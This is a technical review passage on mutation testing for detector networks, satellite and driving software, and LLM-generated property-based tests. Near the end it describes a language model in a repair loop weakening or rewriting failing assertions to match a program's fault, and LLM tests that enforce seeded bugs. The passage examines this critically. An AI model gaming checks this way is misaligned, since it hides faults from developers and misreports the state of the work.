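The results show that the new scores differ between test suites, but not that a higher score means a better suite. The average number of faces per image would also separate TIAGo Pro's three suites perfectly, although it doesn't measure their quality. When Humbatova and colleagues tested DeepCrime, they had built one test set to be weak, which gave them a reference point that UAMTERS lacks.

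The screw detector comes closest to providing a check on the scores, since images with poor lighting should reveal more faults than images in normal light. Both scores rank the poorly lit suite higher, and the plain score separates the two suites more clearly. The normal images killed 11 of the 54 mutants and the poorly lit images killed all 54, while the object-level scores were 0.000 and 0.008 respectively. However, the poorly lit suite has five times as many images, which gives it more chances to kill each mutant.

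Object-level scores have the opposite bias. They are averages, so adding tests can lower them, which can't happen with the plain score. Suppose a mutant misses 5 of the 10 stickers in a test suite, for a miss score of 0.50. If an engineer adds images with 90 easy stickers that the mutant finds, the score drops to 0.05, although the larger suite exposes the same five misses.

The ranking of the face-image suites also depends on whether missed faces are counted as a percentage of all faces or per image. Lu and colleagues conclude that images with fewer faces are more effective, because YuNet's mutants missed 50% of the faces in that suite and only 19% in the crowded one. But the crowded suite exposes more errors per image, at least 1.9 (19% of ten or more faces) compared with at most 1.5 (50% of at most three).

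The real photographs have the lowest object-level score for four of the sticker detectors but the highest for SSD300. This matches the accuracy that Lu and colleagues measured in 2024, when they ran the same detectors with dropout. The four were almost perfect on the real photographs and less accurate on the generated ones, while SSD300 did worse on the real ones. The score may therefore largely reflect how difficult the images are for a particular detector, which an engineer could estimate without making mutants.

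The uncertainty-aware scores seem to add little to the miss score. For Faster R-CNN, the miss scores on the three suites are 0.000, 0.015 and 0.025, and the scores based on the variation ratio of matched objects are 0.000, 0.015 and 0.023. For missed objects, four of the five measures give identical values to three decimal places on every network. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the measures include quantities as different as a share of labels and an area in an image. A missed object has no box in the mutant's output to measure, so the program probably fills in a fixed value.

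Lu and colleagues also compared scores only on their own mutants. They did not run DeepMutation or DeepCrime on the same detectors, so it is unknown whether random dropout distinguishes between test suites better than a fixed fault would.

### Seeded noise and real uncertainty

Monte Carlo dropout normally uses a network trained with dropout. *Monte Carlo DropBlock for Modelling Uncertainty in Object Detection* (2021), the source of the MCB operator, likewise drops blocks during both training and testing. The robots' networks were trained without dropout, so part of the damage may come from introducing it at testing rather than from uncertainty the networks already had.

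Ledda and colleagues studied this kind of late dropout. It worked well on several small numerical tasks, but on a network that counts people in crowds, the error grew exponentially at ordinary drop probabilities, so they reduced the range to between 0.001 and 0.01. The weakest UAMTERS setting is ten times their strongest, but the settings are not directly comparable because Ledda and colleagues put dropout before almost every convolutional layer, while UAMTERS changes only three layers. Among the robots' networks, the same range of UAMTERS settings made Faster R-CNN miss at most 2.5% of the objects on average, while the two YuNet networks missed between 17% and 50%.

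The spread between passes also needs rescaling before it says much about the size of the errors. Ledda and colleagues multiply the variance by

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{(y_n - \hat y_n)^2}{\hat\sigma_n^2}$$

where $y_n$ is the correct value, $\hat y_n$ the prediction and $\hat\sigma_n^2$ the variance over the passes. If the squared error is typically four times the variance, $C$ is 4. An engineer could use a similar comparison to choose a realistic drop probability for each network. UAMTERS instead takes its settings from earlier studies and applies them to every network.

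Random dropout also differs from real uncertainty in how often errors repeat. If a mutant misses a sticker in 30% of passes and the robot takes three photographs, the mutant misses the sticker in all three only 2.7% of the time, so taking more photographs looks like a good remedy. But a real detector may miss a foil sticker in every photograph if its training images included none. DTI's training images show mainly Lenovo laptops in clean conditions, so repeated errors of this kind are likely on other brands.

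### How the estimator affects the result

UAMTERS assumes that more uncertainty leads to more failures. In the sticker detectors, the 2024 study found a modest link between higher uncertainty and lower accuracy, with correlations between entropy and accuracy of −0.16 to −0.53, depending on the detector.

Its main evidence is that the scores rise with the drop probability. With MCD, the rank correlation between the drop probability and the IoU-based score was 1.000 on all eight networks. With MCB, larger blocks generally had more effect than higher drop probabilities. These results are a useful check on the operators because they confirm that removing more of a network does more damage. They don't show that the scores would detect uncertainty from another source, since dropout both creates the uncertainty and provides the forward passes used to measure it.

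Some of the uncertainty-aware scores moved in the wrong direction. On the YuNet networks, the score based on the predictive surface of matched faces fell as the drop probability rose, with a correlation of −0.95. Lu and colleagues suggest that the mutants missed the difficult faces, so the matches included only easy ones with stable boxes.

The estimate also depends on the network, as results from other detectors show. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compares ordinary photographs with other kinds of image, including tattoos. On the tattoos, Faster R-CNN lost about 76% of its accuracy, and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. Another detector, RT-DETR, lost about 69%, but its entropy hardly changed, so a score based on entropy would barely reflect the loss.

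*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles gave mostly overconfident estimates in busy street scenes, because it was hard to group the boxes from different passes into objects. More passes did not help. TIAGo Pro's crowded images may have the same problem. If so, some of the differences in its uncertainty-aware scores would come from the grouping.

### Mutants that fail only sometimes

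If a mutant misses a sticker in 30% of runs, ten runs have a 97% chance of exposing the fault at least once. The plain score depends on how many failures are enough for a kill. If chance means even odds and the engineer runs the mutant 20 times, an image kills it at the 5% significance level only if at least 15 runs go wrong. A mutant that misses the sticker in half of its runs would survive, although a robot with that fault would be useless.

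An object-level score averaged over the runs gives partial credit for such failures, but it does not distinguish between two kinds of fault. One mutant may miss the same sticker out of ten on every run, while another misses each of the ten on a tenth of its runs. Both have a miss score of 0.10. The first fault is easy to reproduce and may point to a gap in the training images, while the second could disappear if the robot took another photograph. An engineer needs the failure rate for each object to tell them apart.

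Lu and colleagues judged every failure by the detector's output, and no robot moved in the experiments. The scores therefore count wrong outputs, which may not cause a robot to misbehave. The combined score also weights misses and ghosts equally, although leaving a sticker in place is usually less serious than scraping a bare lid.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calculates uncertainty while a simulated car drives and checks whether high values predict failures of the whole vehicle. Deep ensembles detected most of these failures without false alarms. A similar experiment for the sticker robot would let each mutant control sticker removal and count how many stickers remain and how many laptops are damaged.

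## Faulty messages between the modules of a driving system

Whether a missed object matters depends on the software that receives the detector's output. A modular driving system divides the task of driving among several programs. Perception turns camera images and laser scans into a list of objects, each with a position and a bounding box. Prediction estimates where those objects will move, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Baidu's Apollo and the open-source project Autoware both work this way. The steering networks in the Udacity experiments have no such modules.

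The modules communicate through messages. Perception publishes its list of objects under a named topic, and planning subscribes to that topic. A tester can seed faults with a small program that intercepts the messages on a topic and removes a detected vehicle, adds a phantom one, shifts a bounding box or delays an update. The tester can make the fault start under a set condition and last for a set time, without changing the network itself.

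Shin gives an example of why the messages between modules need their own tests. Glare causes the perception module to misclassify a pedestrian as a shadow, and the planning module has a rule to drive through shadows. More training data would make this error rarer, but no network will be perfect, so the planning module has to handle information that may be wrong. Mutating the messages it receives tests directly whether it can do so.

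### Origin in satellite software

In *Data-driven Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Viganò, Cornejo and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of mutating the data that components exchange. They worked with the European Space Agency and two satellite makers, GomSpace and LuxSpace. A satellite's positioning receiver and attitude control often run on separate hardware, and most tests replace them with simulators, so engineers can't mutate these components' code. Many serious failures also arise between components, for example when one sends a temperature in kelvin and the other expects degrees Celsius.

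The DaMAT tool needs a table in which engineers list the values in each type of message and the faults to apply to them. DaMAT has twelve operators for applying these faults. One replaces a voltage that should lie between 8.5 and 14.5 V with a value just outside that range. Others add a constant, flip bits or repeat an old value. Some replace an abnormal value with a normal one. These have no effect unless a test includes an abnormal value, so they show when the tests cover only normal operation.

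Viganò and colleagues applied DaMAT to ESAIL, a satellite that had been in orbit since 2020, and to LIBP, a library that manages the settings of small satellites. ESAIL had 384 tests and LIBP had 170. A mutant counted as killed if at least one test failed.

| Component | Mutants | Tests use the message type | Tests trigger the fault | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESAIL attitude control | 172 | 135 | 100 | 45 |
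| ESAIL positioning | 23 | 23 | 22 | 21 |
| ESAIL payload data | 29 | 29 | 24 | 24 |
| LIBP | 44 | 44 | 41 | 37 |

The attitude-control tests killed 45 of 172 mutants (26%). The other 127 survived for three reasons. No test used the message type that 37 of them alter, 35 needed a value that never occurred in the tests, and 55 altered a message without making any test fail. An engineer would add a test in the first case, change an input in the second and improve an oracle in the third. DaMAT therefore separately reports the share of message types covered, the share of mutants triggered among the 135 whose message type was used (100/135, or 74%), and the share of triggered mutants killed (45/100, or 45%).

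All 55 undetected faults changed something that a test could have checked. Checks on additional log entries would have detected 39 of them, checks on additional state variables 14, and checks on the content of error messages 2. Viganò and colleagues examined the surviving mutants of all four components with the engineers and found that none was equivalent. However, they give two different counts of surviving LIBP mutants, 4 in the results and 45 in the discussion of equivalent mutants.

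Setting up the attitude-control mutants took about 20 working hours, and running them took 947 hours of computing time. Viganò and colleagues estimate that mutating all of ESAIL's code would take up to 589,000 hours.

None of this software had a learned component. A failed test did not necessarily mean danger to the satellite, since a missing check on a log entry counted as much as one on the satellite's orientation.

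### Operators from a hazard analysis

Shin proposes applying the idea to driving systems, calls this safety-aware mutation testing, and relates both the faults and the kill criterion to safety. The paper reports no experiments.

The faults come from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats safety as a matter of control rather than of reliable parts. The analyst starts with a safety constraint, such as "the car must keep more than 2 m from any obstacle", and then lists unsafe control actions, which are commands that could break it. For example, the planning module might keep the car's speed constant when a van is standing ahead. The analyst then looks for causes, such as a message from the perception module that omits the van. This cause leads to a mutation operator that intercepts the messages from perception to planning and deletes one object. Its parameters are which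 object to delete, when to start and for how long.

Shin claims that this procedure ensures realistic mutants, but the procedure, like DeepCrime, determines only the kind of fault. The tester still has to decide whether the van disappears for a tenth of a second or for ten seconds.

A mutant is weakly killed if the altered message changes the output of the control module, such as the steering angle or the throttle, without changing the safety outcome. It is strongly killed if it violates a safety constraint that the original system satisfies in the same scenario. The strong criterion is close to that of property-based mutation testing. The weak criterion is stricter than in classical weak mutation testing, because the fault has to pass through planning and change the control output.

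### A van that disappears for one second

The following example applies the scheme to a car with invented numbers. The car drives at 20 m/s towards a stopped van. Planning brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as perception's messages show an obstacle within 30 m, and holds the current speed if they show none. From 20 m/s, the car needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \cdot 8} = 25 \text{ m}$$

to stop, so the original always stops 5 m short of the van. The mutant deletes the van from every message between $t = 2$ and $t = 3$ s.

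| Distance at $t = 0$ | Original | Mutant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 m | Stops 5 m short | Stops 5 m short | Not killed |
| 88 m | Stops 5 m short | Stops 3 m short | Weakly killed |
| 70 m | Stops 5 m short | Hits the van at 15 m/s | Strongly killed |

From 110 m, the car should begin to brake at $t = 4$ s. The van has reappeared by then, so the fault has no effect. From 88 m, the car should brake at $t = 2.9$ s but brakes at 3.0 s instead. The safety margin covers the extra 2 m it travels at full speed, so it still stops outside the 2 m limit. From 70 m, the car should begin to brake at $t = 2$ s, exactly when the van disappears. When the van reappears, the car is 10 m away and needs 25 m to stop.

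For a start at distance $D$ between 70 and 90 m, the car covers 60 m before it sees the van again and then needs 25 m to stop. The final gap is therefore

$$D - 60 - 25 = D - 85$$

where a negative value means a collision. The gap exceeds 2 m only if $D$ is more than 87 m, and from 90 m upwards the fault has no effect. Only starts in the 3 m between these limits produce a weak kill without a strong one. Closer starts, down to 30 m, all break the rule.

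### Three places to seed the fault

Other researchers have experimented with faults of this sort, but none aimed to score a set of tests. Their experiments differ in where the fault enters the system.

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) altered the sensor data before it reached the perception module. Their tool, FADE, simulates 16 camera faults, such as a broken lens or raindrops, and 8 faults of LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. They tested Apollo, which combines data from both sensors, in the SORA-SVL simulator. They paired each fault with 100 traffic scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times.

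FADE first runs a scenario without the fault and continues only if Apollo drives safely. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most successful candidates, then adjusts the fault's settings to bring the car closer to a collision and further from its original path. A violation occurs if the car collides, obstructs another road user, speeds, runs a red light or fails to reach a destination that it reached without the fault. To guard against isolated failures, FADE counts a fault as dangerous in a scenario only if more than five of its settings cause a violation.

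In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) changed the information that passes from perception to control. They call these changes hallucinations because the control module receives a false picture of the traffic with no sign that it is false. In their scenario, a car has to find a gap between five vehicles crossing a junction without traffic lights. The simulator OpenDS runs the traffic, and MATLAB runs the control software. They compared 9,661 runs with the injection module on to 8,695 baseline runs, and recorded collisions and the smallest distance to another vehicle. The experiment used no neural network. The car's perception was based on the simulator's true positions, with a limited field of view and some sensor error.

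Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, altered the output of the neural network in Comma.ai's OpenPilot. OpenPilot has no separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Its network estimates the distance to the car ahead and the desired curvature of the path directly from camera images, and other software turns these estimates into speed and steering commands. Shin allows for such designs, as long as a tester can identify messages between distinct components.

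Chen and colleagues wanted to study adversarial patches, which are patterns on the road or another vehicle that mislead a network. Only some patches succeed, so they changed the network's estimates directly, by amounts taken from earlier studies. Each fault had a target, a size, a trigger and a duration. For instance, distance errors of 10 m or more began once the car ahead was within 80 m. The experiments used the MetaDrive simulator and six scenarios, including one where the car ahead brakes to a stop and one where another car cuts in. Each simulation lasted 100 seconds, and the hazards studied were collisions and lane departures.

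### Which faults the car absorbs

Apollo tolerated a misaligned camera almost perfectly but not a misaligned LiDAR. The table pairs faults with similar causes and gives the average number of violations that Tian and colleagues found in 100 scenarios.

| Cause | Camera fault | LiDAR fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor displaced | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

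They attribute the difference to the way Apollo combines the sensors. LiDAR supplies the distances, so it can correct a shifted image, but the camera can't correct wrong distances. Each of the eight LiDAR faults caused an average of at least 51 violations, while the worst camera fault, a broken lens, caused an average of 34.2.

These figures do not measure how often a tilted scanner would cause an accident on the road, because FADE searches for the worst settings and the count depends on how large a tilt it is allowed to try. The ranges for camera and LiDAR faults may also not be equally severe, which weakens the comparison between the sensors.

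To check the simulations, Tian and colleagues reproduced five kinds of fault on a real car running Apollo, for example by covering part of the lens with paper. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users. On average, 60% of the selected violations recurred with the lens partly covered, and 92% with strong light shining into both sensors. They tried only cases that had failed in simulation, so the trial does not show whether faults that Apollo tolerated in simulation are also harmless on the road.

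The odds of a collision at the simulated junction varied greatly with the kind of hallucination. Collisions occurred in only about 1% of the baseline runs, so the odds in the table are close to ordinary probabilities.

| Hallucination | What control receives | Odds of a collision relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One vehicle is missing | 5.2 |
| Blind region | A sector of 40° to 60° is empty | 4.9 |
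| Angular drift | Positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 |
| Phantom | An extra vehicle appears | 2.2 |
| Latency | Information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 s late | 1.8 |
| Linear drift | All distances are multiplied by a factor between 0 and 2 | 1.5 (not significant) |

The averages hide large differences between settings. A delay of 0.29 s did not significantly change the odds of a collision, but a delay of 0.58 s tripled them. Rotating the positions by 25° to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Faults affecting the first crossing vehicle raised the odds about sixfold, but the same faults applied to the third vehicle lowered them to about a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues think these patterns depend on the layout and traffic of the one junction they tested. A tester who tried only rotations to the left would wrongly conclude that the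 car tolerates a misaligned camera.

Their results for distance are less reliable. The smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 m in the baseline, and it was 1.73 m lower in runs assigned a "permanent" hallucination. But a single random draw at the start decided whether such a run contained a hallucination at all. The probabilities were 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, so only about 18% of these runs did. Even if the distance had fallen to zero in every one of them, the average would have dropped by only

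$$0.182 \times 8.62 \approx 1.57 \text{ m}$$

The runs without a hallucination must therefore also have differed from the baseline, perhaps because switching on the injection module changed the timing of the simulation. The collision results look more plausible, because the odds of a collision did not rise significantly at probabilities of 1% and 5% but were 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often each fault was active.

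In the OpenPilot experiments, much depended on whether the emergency brake used the network's distance estimate or its own sensor. Chen and colleagues simulated a brake that starts when the time to collision, in seconds, falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. At 50 mph (22.4 m/s), the limit is 5.9 s. If the car ahead drives at 30 mph, the gap closes at 8.9 m/s, so braking starts at about 53 m. If a fault makes the car ahead seem 15 m further away, a brake that relies on the network's estimate starts about 1.7 s later, at a true distance of 38 m, while one with its own sensor still starts at 53 m.

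Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the emergency brake needs an independent sensor. They found that faults in the steering estimate were harder to counter than faults in the distance, although very alert simulated drivers prevented more of the resulting accidents. Basic safety mechanisms and driver intervention were sometimes more effective than a learned method for correcting the faults. OpenPilot also braked late without any fault. If it already breaks the safety constraint in a scenario without a mutation, that scenario can't strongly kill a mutant.

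### What message faults add and what they leave out

Some faults exist only between modules. A network may detect a van correctly, but its message may arrive half a second late because the processor is overloaded, or may use a coordinate system that planning does not expect. Changing the network's weights does not represent either fault well. Message faults can also represent a module crash, since planning then stops receiving updates.

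Changing the messages also lets the tester control the fault in physical units. If a tester adds noise to a detector's weights, a van may disappear, shift or turn into a lorry, and only a test run will show which. Deleting the van from the messages for one second has the same direct effect every time. The tester doesn't need to retrain the network either, so random differences between training runs cannot affect the comparison.

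A message fault doesn't show whether the network would ever make that mistake. Suppose one network misses a stopped van in one image out of ten, and another misses it in one out of ten thousand. Deleting the van produces the same mutant with either network, and the same scenarios would kill it. The result shows how the car copes with a missing van, but not which colours, angles or weather make the van hard to detect. Because the mutant doesn't depend on the network, Nascimento and colleagues could run their whole experiment without one.

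A real network's mistakes also depend on the scene. Glare may hide both the van and the lane markings for as long as the car drives towards the sun. An operator that deletes one object for exactly one second would miss this dependence. FADE captures more of it because Apollo's own networks process the altered images. When strong light affected the camera and LiDAR together, neither sensor could make up for the other, and violations became more frequent. A reddish colour cast made Apollo mistake green traffic lights for red ones, and a yellowish cast made it mistake yellow lights for green ones.

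Engineers could use both methods in turn, first recording the perception module's errors when its sensors are faulty, then replaying those errors as message faults in many more scenarios. The recordings would also help them choose realistic fault durations, which a hazard analysis does not supply.

### Harmless mutants and inadequate tests

If a mutant survives, either the car can cope with the fault or the tests never put the car in a dangerous situation. Shin proposes a rule for telling these cases apart. If the mutant doesn't change the control signals in any scenario in the test suite, the tester treats it as equivalent. Otherwise, the mutant counts as killable, and an adequate suite must include a scenario that strongly kills it.

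The rule can misclassify mutants in both directions. In the van example, if every run in a suite starts more than 90 m away, the mutant never changes the control signals. The rule would label it equivalent and remove it from the score, although a start at 70 m leads to a crash. The rule would wrongly remove more mutants when the test suite is weaker.

A shorter fault produces the opposite error. If the van disappears for only 0.1 s, the car loses at most 2 m of its 5 m margin. The fault changes the braking signal in some scenarios, so the rule counts the mutant as killable. But no starting distance can make this car break the 2 m limit, so a tester could search indefinitely for a strong kill. In property-based mutation testing, such mutants are called trivially different.

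Even this verdict holds only for the conditions tested. On a damp road where the brakes reach 7.5 m/s², the original stops 3.3 m short of the van and the mutant 1.3 m short. The test then strongly kills the 0.1 s fault. A tester who calls a mutant harmless should therefore state the range of speeds and road conditions for which this is true.

DaMAT's measures suggest a better order of checks. The tester first confirms that the fault altered at least one message, since a fault that never became active does not test the car. If it did, the tester then checks whether the control signals changed by more than they do between repeated runs of the original system, because driving simulators are not fully repeatable. A mutant that fails either check needs to be run in new scenarios before anyone declares it equivalent.

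The search for those scenarios should keep the fault fixed and vary the traffic, the weather and the starting positions. FADE instead keeps the scenario fixed and varies the fault, which shows how fragile the car is but not whether a test suite is adequate. In FADE's experiments, random fault settings found fewer violations than the genetic algorithm did with the same number of attempts, so a random search that finds no violations is weak evidence that a mutant is harmless.

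Shin also suggests ruling out some mutants without simulation. If the system gives LiDAR far more weight than the camera, an analysis of the data flow might show that camera faults cannot affect the controls. FADE's results support this for a tilted camera, which caused 0.6 violations in 100 scenarios, but a broken lens on the same camera in the same system caused 34.2. Ruling out all camera mutants on these grounds would therefore discard some of the most useful ones.

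A tester can check whether a safety mechanism is masking a fault by switching the mechanism off and repeating the run. Chen and colleagues ran OpenPilot with the emergency brake disabled, with it relying on faulty data, and with it using an independent sensor. If a mutant crashes only when the brake is off, the scenario was dangerous enough to expose the fault and the brake prevented the accident. If the mutant doesn't crash with the brake off, the brake was not the reason it survived, and the tester should look for a harder scenario.

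## Property-based tests written by a language model

Property-based tests can detect a mutant only if it violates a property that has been written down. In the experiments so far, engineers and researchers chose these properties. ChekProp, a tool by Etemadi and colleagues, instead uses a large language model to infer the properties a cyber-physical system should satisfy from information about the system, and to write tests for them with the Python library Hypothesis.

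### From a description to a test

ChekProp combines four things in one prompt:

1. A description of the system in ordinary language.
2. The system's Python code.
3. At least one unit test, which shows how to start the system and read its state.
4. Instructions to extract properties from the description and the code, learn the interface from the unit test, and write property-based tests with Hypothesis.

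ChekProp then runs the tests. In the full design, it returns any failing tests to the model with their error messages and asks for a better version, repeating this until every test passes or it reaches the attempt limit. Etemadi and colleagues switched this loop off for their evaluation and used the first answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

A Hypothesis test is a Python function with a line above it that assigns each argument a strategy, the library's word for a generator. Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*).

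The main example in the ChekProp paper is a pneumatic machine that picks up an object and moves it. One cylinder moves up and down, and the other moves left and right. According to the description, each cylinder should move between locations 0 and 2, and going further will break it. The model turned this into a property, which in STL notation would be

$$\square\,\big((0 \le x_A \le 2) \land (0 \le x_B \le 2)\big)$$

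where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the locations of the two cylinders.

The generator draws a total running time between 1 and 100 seconds. It also draws three intervals between 0.1 and 10 seconds, which set the pace of the cylinders, the controllers and the simulation. The test body builds a simulated machine with these timings, runs it and collects the recorded states. The assertion checks both locations in every state.

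With a total time of 10 s and a cylinder interval of 2 s, each cylinder has five chances to move. But the generator can draw a total time of 1 s and an interval of 10 s, in which case the cylinders never move and the test passes without checking anything useful. The simulation also waits in real time, so 100 runs averaging 50 s would take about 83 minutes.

The timings matter less to this property than one might expect from the generator. In the code, a cylinder moves one unit per step, starts only from an end position and stops when it reaches an end position. Its location is therefore always 0, 1 or 2, barring a rare clash between parallel parts of the program. The test is more useful for catching later mistakes. If a programmer deleted the line that stops the cylinder, the cylinder could continue to 3, but only in runs with at least three steps.

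### What the simulated cylinders leave out

A mock is software that stands in for the physical part of a system. In this mock, a cylinder's location is a whole number that the program raises or lowers by one and stores directly in the sensor. The sensor reading is therefore always correct, and the cylinder always reaches its target. The mock does not model air pressure, friction, load or worn seals. A real cylinder could go past location 2 because a valve closes late, or jam halfway while the controller continues as if it had arrived.

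The test therefore checks the control logic assuming the hardware works perfectly. It cannot show whether the machine will stay within its limits, even though the property seems to be about that.

### Assertions as run-time monitors

Etemadi and colleagues also propose reusing the tests after deployment, but they did not test this phase. The real controller and sensors would supply the inputs, so the generator would no longer be needed. A monitor between the controller and the machine would replace the test body and collect the current state. The assertion would become a guard, and if the state violated it, the monitor could raise a warning or block the next command.

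A guard taken directly from a test may act too late. If the monitor checks whether the measured location is between 0 and 2, it detects a violation only after the cylinder has gone too far. In the mock, the monitor could instead add the next movement to the current location and block a command that would move the cylinder to 3. Real machines also need a safety margin because they don't stop at once. A car that needs 25 m to stop must brake at least 27 m from a van to keep a 2 m gap.

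Wrong properties also do more harm in a monitor than in a test, because they could block a correct command while the machine is running instead of just wasting some of a developer's time.

### How well the properties matched

Etemadi and colleagues ran ChekProp on nine programs. Two were the pneumatic machine and a room thermostat, both known from research on model checking, which searches a simplified model of a system for violations. The other seven were for the Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, and included a laser tripwire, a line-following robot, a remote-controlled buggy and a library class for input devices.

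Etemadi and colleagues compared the properties ChekProp extracted with a reference list of 19. They took the reference properties for the thermostat and the pneumatic machine from an earlier study by Moradi and colleagues and wrote the others themselves. ChekProp extracted 25 properties, 18 of which matched the list. Recall, the share of reference properties that ChekProp found, was 18/19, reported as 94%. Precision, the share of extracted properties that matched, was 18/25, or 72%.

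The one missing property concerned a reaction game in which a light should turn on and later turn off. The documentation did not explain this behavior. Of the seven extracted properties without a match, Etemadi and colleagues judged three useful, such as the rule that the heater and cooler should both be off between 21 and 23 °C. They judged the other four useless, including one that described a situation that never occurs in practice.

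Of the 18 matches, 15 were exact and three were loose. For the thermostat, the reference property forbids heating above 23 °C, while the extracted one requires the heater to turn on below 21 °C. A faulty thermostat that heats all the time would satisfy the extracted property but violate the reference one. Counting only exact matches gives a recall of 15/19 (79%) and a precision of 15/25 (60%).

### How well the tests ran

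For the 21 properties that they considered relevant, Etemadi and colleagues estimated how long a person would need to make each test run and pass:

| Programs | Tests | Under 1 minute | 1 to 3 minutes | Over 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat and pneumatic machine | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Raspberry Pi programs | 13 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

The reported 47% is the share of tests (10 of 21) that needed less than a minute of work. Eight of those ten were for the two systems that the researchers had implemented themselves, with mocks designed for easy testing. On the Raspberry Pi programs, only 2 of 13 tests (15%) needed so little work. The most common problem was that a test set up the simulated pins once and reused them for every input, although each input needs fresh ones. Etemadi and colleagues suggest adding examples of good mocks to the prompt, along with documentation for all the classes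 involved.

The 85% is the share of generators, 18 of 21, that Etemadi and colleagues judged by manual inspection to cover all or most input partitions. An input partition is a group of inputs that a program should treat alike. A thermostat has at least three, for temperatures that are too cold, comfortable and too warm. The 85% measures only the generators, since a test can cover every partition and still have an assertion too weak to detect a fault.

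None of the nine programs has a learned component. The study seeded no faults and reports no real ones found by the tests, so it does not measure how well the tests detect faults. The definition of executability could even penalise a good test, because if a test fails due to a fault in the program, the evaluation would count the work of making it pass as a repair.

### A generated test with the motors reversed

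ChekProp's test for one of the exact matches reverses the motor directions. The reference property for the line-following robot is that when the left sensor is on, the left motor should run backwards and the right motor forwards. The unit test in the prompt switches on the left sensor and checks that the right motor runs forwards, but the generated test in the paper's appendix checks that it runs backwards.

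The likely cause is confusing code. When the left sensor is on, the program sets a variable called "right_mot" to −1, but it later passes the two motor variables in swapped order, so the left motor receives the −1. The model seems to have relied on the variable names. Etemadi and colleagues compared the properties without considering how the tests implemented them, which may be why they missed the reversal.

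The robot's program is correct, so this test would fail and a developer would probably notice the mistake. If the program did reverse the motors, the test would pass and make the fault look intended.

### When the model copies a fault from the code

Suppose a programmer types 25 instead of 23 as the thermostat's upper limit. A language model that relies on the description will write a test that checks that the cooler is on above 23 °C, and this test will reveal the fault. If the model relies on the code instead, it will check that both devices are off between 21 and 25 °C, and the test will pass despite the fault.

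Language models tend to rely on what the code does, even when it is wrong. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model was worse at recognising correct assertions when it was shown faulty code. In one case, it rejected a correct assertion because the faulty method returned a different value.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured the effect with mutants. They seeded faults into 145 past code changes in three Python libraries, keeping only mutants that the library's own tests missed and that some other test could kill. A language model then wrote tests from the faulty code, without seeing the correct version. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the model's tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. These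 were ordinary tests, not property-based ones, and the model had no separate description of the intended behaviour, so the rates for ChekProp could be lower.

ChekProp's repair loop could make the problem worse because it has the model fix failed assertions just as it fixes syntax errors. If the assertion is right and the program is wrong, the easiest way to make the test pass is to weaken the assertion or change it to match the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues describe the same practice in existing test generators, which repair or discard failing tests. A safer loop would repair syntax errors automatically but show failed assertions to a person.

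Another remedy is to withhold the code from the model until it has written the properties. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Spec-Driven PBT* on 25 applications that coding agents had built from requirements documents. Their agent first wrote properties from the requirements, then read the code to find inputs that might violate them. It could also add properties at that stage. A second agent worked from the code alone.

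| | Requirements first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this agent alone | 56 | 43 |

The bugs that only the requirements-first agent found tended to violate documented workflows, while many of those that only the other agent found involved malformed or out-of-range inputs. The agents' prompts also differed in other ways. Another language model decided which failures were bugs, with a manual check of 25. When Shukla and colleagues restricted one agent to properties from the requirements and another to properties from the code, the requirements agent found fewer bugs. The code is therefore still a useful source, especially of unusual inputs.

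ChekProp could follow the same order by sending the description first and adding the code and unit test only after the model has listed the properties. This would help only if the description is complete, and the missing property of the reaction game shows that it may not be.

### Seeding faults to check the tests

An experiment with mutants could show how often ChekProp copies faults. A researcher would seed a fault into one of the nine programs, leave the description unchanged, let ChekProp write tests from the mutant, and run each test on both the mutant and the original. The four categories that Charoosaei and colleagues use would then apply. For a thermostat with an upper limit of 25 °C instead of 23 °C, and ignoring the delay before the controller reacts, the possible results are:

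| Property in the test | Mutant | Original | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler on above 23 °C | fails | passes | Fault-revealing |
| Both devices off from 21 to 25 °C | passes | fails | Fault-enforcing |
| Heater on below 21 °C | passes | passes | Weak |
| Heater on at 22 °C | fails | fails | Invalid |

Only the first result counts as a kill under the property-based criterion of Bartocci and colleagues. A plain mutation score would combine the other three, even though a test that requires the faulty behaviour is worse than one that misses the fault. The researcher should leave out mutants that the unit test in the prompt already kills, because that test could reveal the correct behaviour. Several programs run their parts in parallel, so the researcher should run each test more than once on both versions.

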